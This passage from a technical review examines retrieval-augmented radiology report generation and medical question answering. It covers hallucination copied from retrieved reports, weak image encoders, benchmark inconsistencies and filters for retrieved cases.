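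F1 can also rise even when retrieval introduces new errors. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a retrieval module to a basic generator. F1 rose from 0.460 to 0.477 and recall from 0.490 to 0.547, but precision fell from 0.487 to 0.473, and their automatic measure of hallucination rose from 41.5% to 46.0%. The full system, which also weighs the sources case by case and predicts the status of each finding, reduced hallucination to 39.1%.

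### Retrieval for chest CT

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for CT in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*. They used CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans and reports from one institution, with 46,407 scans for training and 2,987 for testing. They measured clinical F1 across 18 abnormalities, giving common ones more weight. Retrieval raised F1 from 0.455 to 0.480 for a generator with 8 billion parameters and from 0.405 to 0.426 for one with 70 billion.

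Part of the smaller model's gain came from its training. The model trained to use retrieval scored 0.462 with retrieval switched off, so the retrieved text added 0.018.

Liang and colleagues argue that the image embeddings limit both models. They measured how many independent directions account for 90% of the variation between embeddings. The count was 243 out of 512 for CLIP on everyday photographs, but 2 for one version of the embeddings from CT-CLIP, a similar encoder for CT. Chest scans look much alike, and contrastive training matches a whole scan with a whole report, so it does little to make the encoder represent small differences in detail. Simple classifiers could still detect some abnormalities from the embeddings, such as pleural effusion, but detecting an effusion does not require information about its side or size.

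The two-direction figure overstates the problem for the generator, which received a different version of the CT-CLIP embedding that needed about 110 directions. The generator also received one embedding each for the lungs, heart, oesophagus and aorta, but five embeddings are still a very short description of a whole CT scan.

Classifiers that used only the two largest directions were barely better than chance, while those that used the smaller half of the directions did much better. This is a more direct problem for the search, because cosine similarity mostly reflects large differences, such as chest width in the earlier toy example. A trained generator can learn to amplify small differences.

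Liang and colleagues measured the effect on search with the Jaccard index, which is the number of abnormalities two cases share divided by the number present in at least one of them. If one patient has an effusion and a nodule and another has an effusion and emphysema, they share one of three abnormalities, so the index is 0.33. For the lungs, the ten nearest cases by image had an average index of 0.351. Choosing cases by their true labels gave 0.992, so the database contained good matches that the image search didn't find.

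Their system, AdaRAG-CT, therefore also searches with text that the generator has begun to write:

1. The generator produces a special marker when it needs help with the next sentence.
2. It writes a tentative version of that sentence.
3. The program uses this sentence to search about 572,000 stored sentences, sorted by organ, and selects three that are relevant but not too similar to one another.
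4. The program deletes the tentative sentence, and the generator writes it again with the three retrieved sentences in its input.

To teach the generator when to produce the marker, Liang and colleagues placed markers before the sentences in radiologists' reports that the basic model predicted worst, up to four per report. For 70% of the training reports, they searched with the radiologist's own sentence, which usually returned good matches. For the other 30%, they used a realistic search so that the generator also learned to handle poor matches.

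Adaptive retrieval ran an average of 1.48 searches per report. Searching at fixed intervals did slightly better on clinical F1 when the interval was well chosen (0.494), but fell below the model without retrieval when searches were too frequent (0.453). Adaptive retrieval's advantages were therefore closer wording and no interval to tune. It still depends on the generator's tentative sentence. If that sentence says there are no nodules, the search will tend to return others that say the same.

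Liang and colleagues cite the fact that the 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on the smaller one as further evidence that the encoder is the limit. But the larger model did worse with the same embeddings, which suggests that something in its training also mattered. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the encoder is the limit. On CT-RATE, a model that wrote the report directly had a macro-F1 of 0.391, while one that first wrote a description of the patient's condition reached 0.540. That gain is much larger than AdaRAG-CT's and required no similar cases.

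### The strongest models without a case database

Among parametric models for chest X-rays, UniRG-CXR led the February 2026 ReXrank leaderboard, which scores models on the same test sets. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained from Qwen3-VL-8B on more than 560,000 examinations from over 80 institutions. The model first learned to reproduce radiologists' reports, then was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 reports for each case, a program scored them against the radiologist's report, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

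The score first combined RadGraph F1, BERTScore and the similarity of CheXbert embeddings. A second stage added a reward for reports in which a language model counted fewer clinical errors. By such a count, 21.3% of UniRG-CXR's reports had no errors and 14.8% had four or more. For MedVersa, an earlier leading model, the figures were 16.1% and 32.3%.

These counts may overstate UniRG-CXR's advantage because it trained on the same kind of score. Four radiologists found a smaller lead over GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They rated UniRG-CXR 3.92 out of 5 on average and GPT-5 3.77, and counted 2.49 errors per report for UniRG-CXR and 2.58 for GPT-5. UniRG-CXR did clearly better on serious false findings, with 0.29 per report against 0.49, but it still left out an average of 0.88 important findings per report.

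UniRG-CXR also receives the patient's previous X-ray and report when they exist, and this improved its scores. Many published RAG systems leave out this information.

Liu and colleagues did not test similar-case retrieval with UniRG-CXR, and none of the controlled comparisons above started from a model as good. Qi and colleagues added retrieval to Qwen3-VL-8B but did not train the model for report writing. Retrieval has tended to help least when the generator was already good, so an ordinary retriever seems unlikely to improve UniRG-CXR much. FactMM-RAG's results leave open the possibility that a better retriever would help more.

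Other developers also rely on larger training sets. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes MAIRA-X, which was trained on a Mayo Clinic collection of 2.4 million chest X-ray examinations. For CT, DCP-PD has the highest macro-F1 (0.603) in the comparison in *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*. In DCP-PD, a separate model supplies diagnostic predictions to the report writer.

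### Why scores from different papers often don't compare

Published F1 scores for CT-CHAT, a CT report generator, differ between papers even on the same dataset, CT-RATE. The score is 0.184 in Liang and colleagues' comparison, 0.217 in *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* and 0.287 in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026). Liang and colleagues weight conditions by how common they are, while the other two papers weight all conditions equally. Liang and colleagues also took earlier models' scores from the original publications instead of running the models themselves.

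Some tables combine even less similar measures. The results table in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) lists an F1 of 0.216 for ClinFusion-8B. According to a note, GPT-4.1 compared individual claims for this score, and ClinFusion-8B had received context derived from the reference report. Most other F1 scores in the table are based on 18 abnormality labels.

For chest X-rays, "the MIMIC-CXR test set" can mean 2,347 examinations on ReXrank, 2,461 in Hou and colleagues' study, or 3,858 images in the studies by Park and Fan. *RadVLM* (Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) used a test set of 3,282 and removed mentions of earlier films from the reports, which helps models that write no comparisons. Some studies test only the findings section, and others test both the findings and the impression. Requiring a findings section can shrink a test set sharply, since only 62 of the 200 CheXpert Plus studies on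 ReXrank have one, according to *RadMatch* (2026).

Scores also depend on how uncertain labels are treated. For the same reports, RADAR's macro-F1 is 0.460 if "uncertain" counts as negative and 0.497 if it counts as positive. Software requirements can also exclude cases. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) ran MAIRA-2, an earlier Microsoft model, on IU X-Ray, and MAIRA-2's preprocessing rules reduced the test set from 3,306 cases to 3,199.

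The same model can score differently on the same test set when other researchers run it. PromptMRG's published F1 was 0.476, but Fan and colleagues got 0.455. The 0.021 difference is larger than several of the retrieval gains described above.

### At another hospital

Soda and colleagues also tested their generators on IU X-Ray while still retrieving reports from MIMIC-CXR. This setup simulates a small hospital that uses a larger hospital's case database.

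| Generator | Micro-F1, X-ray only | Micro-F1, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, before fine-tuning | 0.063 | 0.377 |
| LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned on IU X-Ray | 0.326 | 0.468 |
| Mistral with CXR-CLIP, before fine-tuning | 0.305 | 0.367 |
| Mistral with CXR-CLIP, fine-tuned on IU X-Ray | 0.376 | 0.468 |

On IU X-Ray, unlike on MIMIC-CXR, retrieval still helped LLaVA-Med considerably after fine-tuning. IU X-Ray supplied fewer than 3,000 images for training, so the Boston reports contained a lot that the generator had not learned. But only the retrieval version had access to that large extra collection. A generator trained on both collections would be a fairer comparison, and the experiment did not include one.

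An alternative to retrieval is to train a model on data from many hospitals and have it write from its weights alone. Liu and colleagues trained a version of UniRG-CXR without any data from IU X-Ray or a private collection of 11,815 American examinations, and on both datasets it outperformed the other models they tested. No study has compared this approach with retrieval under equal conditions.

Both approaches can fail at a hospital very different from the one that supplied the training data. Fan and colleagues tested their system, trained on the Boston data, on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. F1 was 0.071 with retrieval and 0.049 without it, a difference that is not meaningful with so few patients. In Boston, F1 was 0.483. When the researchers supplied the correct status of each finding from the radiologists' reports, F1 in Dalian rose to 0.462. Better phrasing or more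 American cases would therefore probably not have helped much, because the system was misreading the images. Physicians found at least one wrong or unsupported statement in 20 of the 22 reports.

### Experts' judgements in medical question answering

Medical experts have examined retrieval in more detail for question answering, where the database contains reference texts instead of similar patients' reports. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 experts assessed answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of American medical licensing exams. GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama answered each question with and without retrieval. The experts made 80,482 judgements about the passages, the citations and the answers.

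Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The experts rated 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it. For Llama, the share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Both models also left out more of the necessary information when they used retrieval.

Poor search results caused much of the problem. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained information needed for the answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. In one case, a question about whether poison ivy is contagious brought up passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. The models also sometimes left out correct information that they had given without retrieval, particularly when the passages did not contain it.

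Kim and colleagues then had a language model reason about the question and rewrite the query before the search, and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. They tested nine models on 2,374 exam-style questions and four on 1,278 published clinical cases. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

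| Model and test | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, exam-style questions | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 8B, clinical cases | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o, exam-style questions | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o, clinical cases | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4, exam-style questions | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, clinical cases | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Models that did better without retrieval generally gained less from it. The two best, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, gained nothing, even with improved retrieval. Strong models have already learned most of what is in medical textbooks, so the retrieved passages add little and can still cause errors.

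This partly fits the results on report writing. A model can learn established medical knowledge from its training data, but not a new guideline or a patient's own record. Kim and colleagues point out that their tests rarely include such material, where retrieval should be most useful.

### Updating without retraining

Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing a system's Wikipedia index can update its answers without retraining. For medical reports, adding new cases changes the text the generator may receive, but the encoder and generator stay the same.

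Suppose a hospital starts to use a new heart implant and adds 100 reports that mention it. These reports help the next patient only if the encoder places X-rays with the implant close together, which it may not do if its training data had no such X-rays. The generator then has to recognise the implant in the new X-ray or rely on the retrieved text. Retrieval can fail even for familiar diseases. In Liang and colleagues' CT results, the search missed good matches that were already in the database. A fixed set of labels can also exclude new reports. If a system filters cases by 14 predicted labels, a new case passes the filter only if its labels match.

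The IU X-Ray experiment comes closest to testing this claim, because LLaVA-Med benefited from another hospital's reports without any fine-tuning. But Soda and colleagues had adapted the search encoder to IU X-Ray, so the system did need some retraining. When developers change an encoder, they also have to recompute every stored embedding.

A direct test would be to add cases of a new condition to a finished system and evaluate its reports on later patients with that condition. None of the experiments above did this. Adding cases also doesn't remove old ones, which may describe practices that no longer apply.

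### Costs, traceability and privacy

| | Which approach has the advantage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Retrieval, usually by a small margin if the generator is well trained | Measured, but not with the strongest models |
| Rare findings | Retrieval, by a small margin | Measured for less common labels; argued for truly rare diseases |
| Training cost | Depends on whether retrieval is an addition to a trained generator or a substitute for one | Measured |
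| Running cost | Weights alone | Measured in one system |
| Updating | Retrieval | Argued |
| Another hospital | Retrieval, if there is little local training data | Measured, but with unequal data |
| Traceability | Retrieval | Argued |
| Privacy | Unclear | Argued |

Soda and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR with four graphics processors, which took about 7 hours using the X-ray alone and 13 using retrieved reports as well. But retrieval can save training time when it replaces a generator that has to learn to read images, as in RA-RRG, which needed 18 processor-hours.

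In use, the fine-tuned model took 1.99 seconds per image without retrieval and 2.45 seconds with it. The search took only 0.06 seconds. The extra time of about half a second hardly matters for a radiology report, and maintaining the database may well be a bigger burden on a hospital.

Macro-F1 is only a rough guide to performance on rare findings, because even the less common CheXbert labels include fractures and pneumothorax, which any large hospital sees regularly. A single stored case of a truly rare disease could in theory help a model whose weights contain almost no information about the disease, provided the search finds that case.

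A retrieval system can show the reports it used, which a model that writes from its weights alone cannot do. Samanta built a system that requires citations in the draft and declines to answer when confidence is low. The main reported result measures how well the search finds relevant cases, so it doesn't show whether the cited reports support the drafted sentences. In Kim and colleagues' study, only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant. Even an accurate citation of a similar case only shows where a statement may have come from.

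A database has a privacy advantage because a hospital can delete a patient's report from it, while removing that report's influence from trained weights is difficult. But the database keeps other patients' reports available whenever the system runs, and the generator may copy from them. Many systems have both problems. For instance, AdaRAG-CT builds its database from the same reports that trained its generator, so deleting a report from the database would not remove its influence on the weights.

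## When the retrieved case does not match the patient

A pacemaker copied from another patient's report into the breathless woman's draft would be a retrieval-induced hallucination. Idoko and colleagues found that retrieval could double a generator's F1. They also counted these hallucinations and tested the effect of retrieving reports that do not match the patient.

### The experiment

They took 500 examinations from MIMIC-CXR and used 400 as the case database and 100 for testing, with no patient in both groups. The retriever used BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on 15 million images and captions from biomedical papers. The generator was LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model from 2023 with 7 billion weights, and it had no extra training on X-rays or on retrieved text. It wrote three drafts for each test X-ray:

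- one from the X-ray alone
- one from the X-ray and the three closest reports in the database
- one from the X-ray and three deliberately mismatched reports, which shared no abnormality with the patient's own report

CheXbert then labelled the drafts, the supplied reports and the radiologists' reports. A finding counted as a retrieval-induced hallucination if it was positive in the draft and in at least one supplied report but not in the radiologist's report. An earlier version of the analysis used different vocabularies for the drafts and the radiologists' reports, so every mention of "pulmonary edema" counted as a hallucination even when the patient had it. Using the same labeller for all the reports removed that error.

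| | X-ray only | With retrieved reports | With mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Drafts with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Drafts with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 0% | 76% | 98% |

With retrieved reports, F1 doubled, but the share of drafts with an unsupported finding also rose from 32% to 80%. Both can happen because LLaVA-1.5 recognises few abnormalities by itself, and the retrieved reports gave it many more findings to mention, some right and some wrong. In 55 of the 100 examinations, the draft gained a correct finding that LLaVA-1.5 had missed when it had only the X-ray.

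When a patient's X-ray is normal, retrieved reports can lead the generator to add findings the patient doesn't have. For one such patient, the draft written from the X-ray alone correctly mentioned no abnormality. With retrieved reports, the generator added a lung lesion that appeared only in those reports, and with mismatched reports it added six unsupported findings.

### How much of the overlap is coincidence

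Three full reports mention many findings, so a generator could invent a finding that appears in them by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues compared drafts written from the X-ray alone with the reports the generator would have received with retrieval. In 18% of cases, an unsupported finding in the draft also appeared in those reports. They subtracted this 18% from the observed rates and attributed the remaining 58 and 80 percentage points to retrieval.

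That comparison probably understates how often drafts overlap by coincidence, because the drafts written from the X-ray alone contain fewer unsupported findings. Only 32 of them had any, and 18 of those (56%) overlapped with the unseen reports. If retrieval had only made the generator mention more findings, without copying, the same 56% would apply to the 80 drafts with unsupported findings in the retrieval condition, and about 45 would overlap by coincidence, compared with the 76 observed. For mismatched reports the figures would be about 55 and 98. This is a rough estimate, since a draft with several unsupported findings has more chances to overlap than a draft with one. Copying remains the best explanation for much of the increase, and the wording of the drafts is more direct evidence of it.

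### Copied text

Idoko and colleagues searched each draft for a run of at least eight words that also occurred in the supplied reports but not in the radiologist's report for that patient. They found one in 95% of the drafts written with retrieved reports, in all of those written with mismatched reports, and in none of those written from the X-ray alone. The longest copied run in a draft was typically 17 words, and the longest in any draft was 70.

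Some of the copied text is plainly about another patient. Examples include the position of a PICC line (a long catheter inserted through the arm), the statement "right breast is absent" and the phrase "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT". The last phrase is also a comparative hallucination, because it refers to a CT scan that the generator never received. Phrases like these can also compromise the other patient's privacy by exposing their medical history.

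The 95% figure doesn't mean that 95% of the drafts contained an error of this kind, because radiologists often write long stock sentences about a normal heart and normal lungs, and copying one of these may do no harm. Idoko and colleagues give examples of copied personal details but no count of them. LLaVA-1.5 had not learned how radiologists write, so it is also unsurprising that the drafts from the X-ray alone contained no such runs. A generator trained on MIMIC-CXR would probably reproduce some eight-word stock phrases even without retrieval.

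The 76% rate of retrieval-induced hallucination excludes some copied errors. CheXbert has no label for a goitre or a missing breast, and a PICC line copied from another patient's report counts as a correct finding if the new patient has any support device.

### Does the encoder explain the poor matches?

Of the 100 test examinations, 28 were normal. For 24 of these, at least one of the three retrieved reports described an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues take this as evidence that BiomedCLIP's embeddings mainly reflect anatomy and how the technician took the image, so a normal X-ray easily matches a diseased one that looks similar.

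But even a program that picked reports at random would do this to nearly every normal patient. Idoko and colleagues don't give the share of normal examinations in the database. If it was 28%, as in the test set, the probability that at least one of three random reports is abnormal is

1 − 0.28³ = 0.978

So random selection would give about 27 of the 28 normal patients an abnormal report. BiomedCLIP gave one to 24, slightly better than chance. The result mostly reflects the make-up of the database and the decision to retrieve three reports, so it can't show by itself that the embeddings are at fault.

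The expected figure varies widely between collections. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* lists how many examinations in several public datasets are labelled "no finding", and the last column below gives the resulting probability for three random reports.

| Collection | Share with "no finding" | At least one abnormal report among three |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 11% | 99.9% |
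| MIMIC-CXR | 33% | 96.4% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 54% | 84.3% |
| VinDr-CXR | 70% | 65.7% |

The MIMIC-CXR share is consistent with the 33.0% reported in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019). BiomedCLIP's result would equal chance only if about 52% of Idoko and colleagues' database were normal.

Their other figures suggest that the encoder detects disease to some extent. The closest report was normal for 13 of the 28 normal patients, compared with about 8 expected by chance. But a good encoder would do much better, since a database with 28% normal examinations contains about 112 of them and only three have to be retrieved. Requiring all three reports to be normal is also strict. For half of the normal patients to receive three normal reports, each retrieved report would have to be normal about 79% of the time, assuming the three are independent.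 Retrieving fewer reports would make this easier.

Chance also makes the results for abnormal patients look better than they are, because random reports would evidently match many of these patients too. Idoko and colleagues describe retrieval as "far from random", and for 55 of the 72 abnormal examinations (76%), at least one retrieved report shared an abnormality with the patient. But in MIMIC-CXR as a whole, 24% of examinations are positive for pleural effusion and 21% for atelectasis. If the two conditions were independent, three random reports would include a match for a patient with both 78% of the time. The true figure is lower because the conditions often occur together. For a patient with only an effusion, three random reports would include a match 56% of the time.

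The experiment did not test the generator with random reports. Any three reports by radiologists might produce some of the increase in F1, because they show what a report looks like and which conditions are common. In the Mayo Clinic study of impressions, random examples also improved the scores, though those scores measured wording.

### Other evidence about the encoder

There is also evidence from larger databases that encoders struggle to match cases by disease. Denner, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval in Radiology*, searched 1.6 million images with BiomedCLIP and eight other general encoders. BiomedCLIP did best, but it retrieved images of the same body part more accurately than images of the same disease. It also did better on classes with more stored images, which fits the chance calculation. The closest match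 was in the right class for 59.4% of images, but accuracy averaged over classes was only 24.0% because results were poor for rare classes.

BiomedCLIP is also a weak choice for chest X-rays. *CXR-Retrieve* (Erez, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) searched 5,159 X-rays with short queries such as "edema". On average, 22% of BiomedCLIP's top five images showed the requested condition, compared with 50% for CXR-CLIP and 24% for the general-purpose CLIP. These were text queries, so the figures don't apply directly to finding similar X-rays. But in the FactMM-RAG comparison, which did search with X-rays, retrieval with BiomedCLIP led to a much lower F1 than retrieval with an encoder trained on factual overlap.

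In CT, Liang and colleagues separated the effect of the encoder from that of the database. For the lungs, searching with the radiologist's text instead of the image raised the average label overlap from 0.351 to 0.563. A new patient has no report to search with, but the difference shows that the image embeddings caused part of the mismatch.

*Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) reports an even worse result, in which every encoder tested was near chance at retrieving matching CT cases. The researchers suggest that the scanner, the scanning protocol and the patient's build can outweigh disease in the embeddings, and they recommend keyword searches instead. Idoko and colleagues give the same explanation, which is plausible for their X-rays too. To test it on their data, they would have to check whether the retrieved patients resemble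 the new patient in build or positioning more than random patients do.

### Why similarity scores gave no warning

In Idoko and colleagues' experiment, rejecting matches with low similarity scores would not have reliably removed the bad ones. The closest report had an average similarity score of 0.944 when the draft contained a retrieval-induced hallucination and 0.941 when it didn't. The researchers also divided the examinations into four groups of 25 by this score. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, 80%, 80%, 60% and 84% of the drafts contained such a hallucination.

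The scores for the closest reports all lay between 0.860 and 0.979. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*. They scaled each embedding to length 1, averaged the embeddings of a whole dataset and measured the length *R* of the average. *R* is near 0 when the embeddings point in all directions, because they largely cancel out, and 1 when they all point the same way. For BiomedCLIP's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR images, *R* was 0.910.

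For a large dataset, the average cosine between two randomly chosen embeddings is approximately *R*², which is 0.83 here. Two X-rays picked at random therefore already have a high similarity score, and the best of 400 will nearly always look like an excellent match. For one collection of everyday photographs, *R* was 0.739, so the average cosine was only about 0.55.

A narrow range of similarity scores is a problem because much of the variation within it has causes other than disease. In Liang and colleagues' CT data, for example, the largest differences between embeddings revealed little about disease. If good matches always scored slightly higher, a threshold would work even within a narrow range, since a program can easily distinguish 0.941 from 0.944.

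The claim in Idoko and colleagues' abstract that filters based on embedding similarity "cannot work" is stronger than their data support. With 25 drafts per group, the dip to 60% represents five or six fewer drafts and could easily be chance. Only 24 drafts had no retrieval-induced hallucination, too few to reveal a moderate relationship. They also used the score of the closest report, though any of the three could have supplied the error. The ranking did help a little within each patient's results, since the closest report was normal more often than expected by chance. The experiment does show that a high score from this encoder is no reason to trust a match.

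### Choosing reports by their labels

Idoko and colleagues then compared several gates for deciding which of the three retrieved reports reach the generator. One kept only the report with the highest similarity score. Others kept reports whose CheXbert labels agreed closely enough with the patient's, as measured by the Jaccard index. For example, if four findings appear in the patient or the report and they share one, the index is 0.25, so the report passes a threshold of 0.2 but fails one of 0.4. The strictest gate kept a report only if every finding in it was present in the patient.

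| Gate | Reports kept | Unsupported findings per patient | Share of true findings covered | Normal patients with no abnormal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 4 of 28 |
| Highest similarity only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 13 of 28 |
| Jaccard index of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 28 of 28 |
| Jaccard index of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 28 of 28 |
| No findings that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 |

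The threshold of 0.2 removed 61% of the unsupported findings without reducing the share of true findings covered. The fairest comparison is between the similarity gate and the threshold of 0.4, because both keep about one report. The label gate left about a third as many unsupported findings and covered more of the true findings.

These gates use labels from the radiologist's report on the new patient, but that report doesn't exist yet when a real system writes its draft. Using these labels also makes several of the results true by definition. An abnormal report shares no findings with a normal patient, so all the label gates reject it and score 28 of 28. The strictest gate also can't let an unsupported finding through.

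Idoko and colleagues consider the unchanged coverage more informative, but it is also nearly guaranteed. A report that shares no finding with the patient adds nothing to coverage, so removing it cannot lower coverage. Beyond those reports, the 0.2 threshold removes only ones with very little overlap, such as one shared finding out of six. It was harder to predict how much of the unsupported material came from such reports. For the 17 abnormal patients without any matching report, the gate removes every retrieved report, and the generator has to work from the X-ray alone.

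The comparison is also a simulation. Idoko and colleagues counted the findings the generator could copy, but did not generate new drafts from the reports that passed.

When they replaced the true labels with those from LLaVA-1.5's own draft, coverage fell to 0.16 because the draft missed too many findings. They conclude that the gate needs a dedicated classifier. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system with such a classifier for chest CT. The classifier predicts 18 abnormalities, and the program prefers similar cases whose labels fit the predictions. It then selects five reports that together cover as many of the predicted abnormalities as possible. With the same unmodified language model, macro-F1 was 0.393 when the program retrieved cases by image similarity and 0.486 when it also used the predictions. This suggests that predicted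 labels can provide some of the benefit of true labels, at least when the classifier is reasonably good.

### How many mismatches would cancel the benefit

Retrieval raised F1 from 0.201 to 0.402, and mismatched reports lowered it to 0.043. Suppose a share *m* of patients receive reports as bad as the mismatched ones, and the rest receive ordinary retrieved reports. If F1 averaged like a simple proportion, retrieval would stop helping when

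0.402 × (1 − m) + 0.043 × m = 0.201

This gives *m* = 0.201/0.359, or about 56%.

F1 doesn't average this way when a study pools all its decisions. Pooled F1 is twice the number of correct positive labels divided by the total number of positive labels in the drafts and the radiologists' reports, so a patient with more positive labels counts for more. Suppose that total is 4 per patient with ordinary retrieval and 5 with mismatched reports, because those drafts contain more false findings. The break-even point then satisfies

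4 × (1 − m) × (0.402 − 0.201) = 5 × m × (0.201 − 0.043)

and falls to about 50%. Idoko and colleagues don't state how they averaged F1, so "roughly half" is as precise as the answer can be.

A hospital shouldn't treat this as a safety margin. The 0.402 already includes ordinary bad matches, such as the abnormal reports that most normal patients received. The mismatched condition is also extreme, since all three reports are wrong. Most importantly, drafts can have more errors at the same F1. At the 56% point, about 90% of drafts would contain an unsupported finding, compared with 32% from the X-ray alone. Additional correct findings would offset these errors in the score, but a patient with a normal X-ray would get only the errors.

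### Medical and newer models

LLaVA-1.5 was three years old at the time of the study and had not been trained to read X-rays, so it may have depended on retrieved text more than a specialised model would. Two other experiments suggest that better models have the same weakness, though those experiments used different measures.

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on the Indiana chest X-rays. They gave it five reports, including the patient's own. Even so, the added reports made 13.6% of the outputs that had been correct without them wrong, and corrected 28.0% of those that had been wrong. If those rates stayed the same, retrieval would make any model less accurate if it was right more than about 67% of the time without it, since 0.28/(0.28 + 0.136) = 0.67. This fits the earlier pattern of retrieval helping good generators least.

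Jung and Wang trace the problem to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. These weights add up to 1, so a long retrieved text leaves less for the image. They found that retrieval reduced the attention on the image and made it less selective. But in another model they examined, the pattern was the same whether the output was right or wrong, so it doesn't explain why retrieval spoils some outputs and not others. The outputs also most resembled the last part of the retrieved text, and accuracy was higher when the correct information appeared there.

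In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and a newer version of MedGemma, choose one of 12 labels for an X-ray. They then added what appeared to be the patient's previous report, which a radiologist had rewritten to describe a different abnormality. An average of 60.9% of the answers that had been correct from the image alone became wrong, and about two-thirds of those switched to the abnormality in the false report. Text seems to influence these models more strongly than images do, since adding another patient's X-ray as the previous image changed fewer correct answers (35.7%), and only 18% of the new answers matched the abnormality it showed.

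The 60.9% figure is hard to apply to similar-case retrieval for three reasons. The reports supposedly described the same patient, so the models had more reason to rely on them than on a similar patient's report. Genuine previous reports also changed 28.1% of the correct answers. Finally, the models identified only 8% to 36% of the findings correctly from the image alone, so some correct answers were probably guesses that extra text could easily change.

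Simply telling a model to concentrate on the image did not help in either study. Lee and colleagues had more success telling GPT-5.5 to prefer the image when the text disagreed with it. With that instruction, false reports spoiled 37.0% of correct answers, down from 54.8%. Training can also address over-reliance, an approach tried in the medical retrieval system MMed-RAG.

### Small numbers and automatic labels

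The 100 test examinations in Idoko and colleagues' study came from only 27 patients. Examinations of the same patient are likely to look alike and retrieve similar reports, so the results are less certain than they would be with 100 separate patients.

The database was also small. Idoko and colleagues expect that a larger one would provide better matches, and they warn that a hospital with only a few hundred past reports could face the greatest risk. In the random-selection calculation, however, the result depends only on the share of normal reports. A larger database helps only if the encoder can find the better matches in it. In Denner and colleagues' tests, accuracy increased with the number of stored images per class up to about 1,000 and then levelled off. A database of 400 is well below that, so adding cases would probably help, but adding them indefinitely would not fix a weak encoder.

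The labels are also uncertain. In Lee and colleagues' study, the radiologist checked automatic labels for 240 MIMIC-CXR cases and found that 26 (10.8%) needed changing, even though cases with uncertain labels or several abnormalities had already been excluded. The reference reports can also be incomplete. If a radiologist left out a minor finding that is visible on the X-ray, a draft that mentions it counts as a hallucination.

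Two figures in Idoko and colleagues' study are inconsistent. For 5 of the normal patients, the mismatched reports were all normal, so at most 95 drafts could contain an abnormality copied from them, but the reported rate is 98%. The researchers may have counted labels such as "support devices" differently for each figure. A radiologist could resolve such cases by comparing the drafts with the X-rays, but the published results rely on automatic labels alone.

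## Filtering retrieved cases and training the model to weigh them

Developers can protect a draft from bad matches in two ways. They can filter the retrieved reports before the generator receives them, by limiting their number or selecting among them. They can also train the generator to use helpful retrieved text and disregard misleading text.

### Cutting the list where similarity drops

Many systems give the language model a fixed number of retrieved reports, often three or five. The same number can be too low for a patient with many close matches in the database and too high for a patient with only one or two.

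Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MMed-RAG*, describe a system that adjusts the number for each patient. MMed-RAG covers radiology, pathology and ophthalmology. A classifier identifies the kind of image, with 99.83% accuracy, and a retriever trained on that kind returns a ranked list of reports. Write *S*ᵢ for the similarity score of the report at rank *i*. The program compares each score with the next one:

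uᵢ = log( Sᵢ / Sᵢ₊₁ )

It keeps the first *i* reports, where *i* is the first rank at which *u*ᵢ exceeds a threshold γ. Here is an invented list, with γ set to 0.1:

| Rank | Similarity score | uᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.60 | – |

The score falls sharply after the third report, so the generator receives three. In the example that Xia and colleagues plot, the score drops after about nine reports.

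The rule always keeps at least one report, even if the database has no suitable match. It also cuts the list only where similarity drops sharply, so a list of uniformly poor matches (0.41, 0.40, 0.39) is kept in full. And it can't remove a bad report from the top of the list without removing everything below it.

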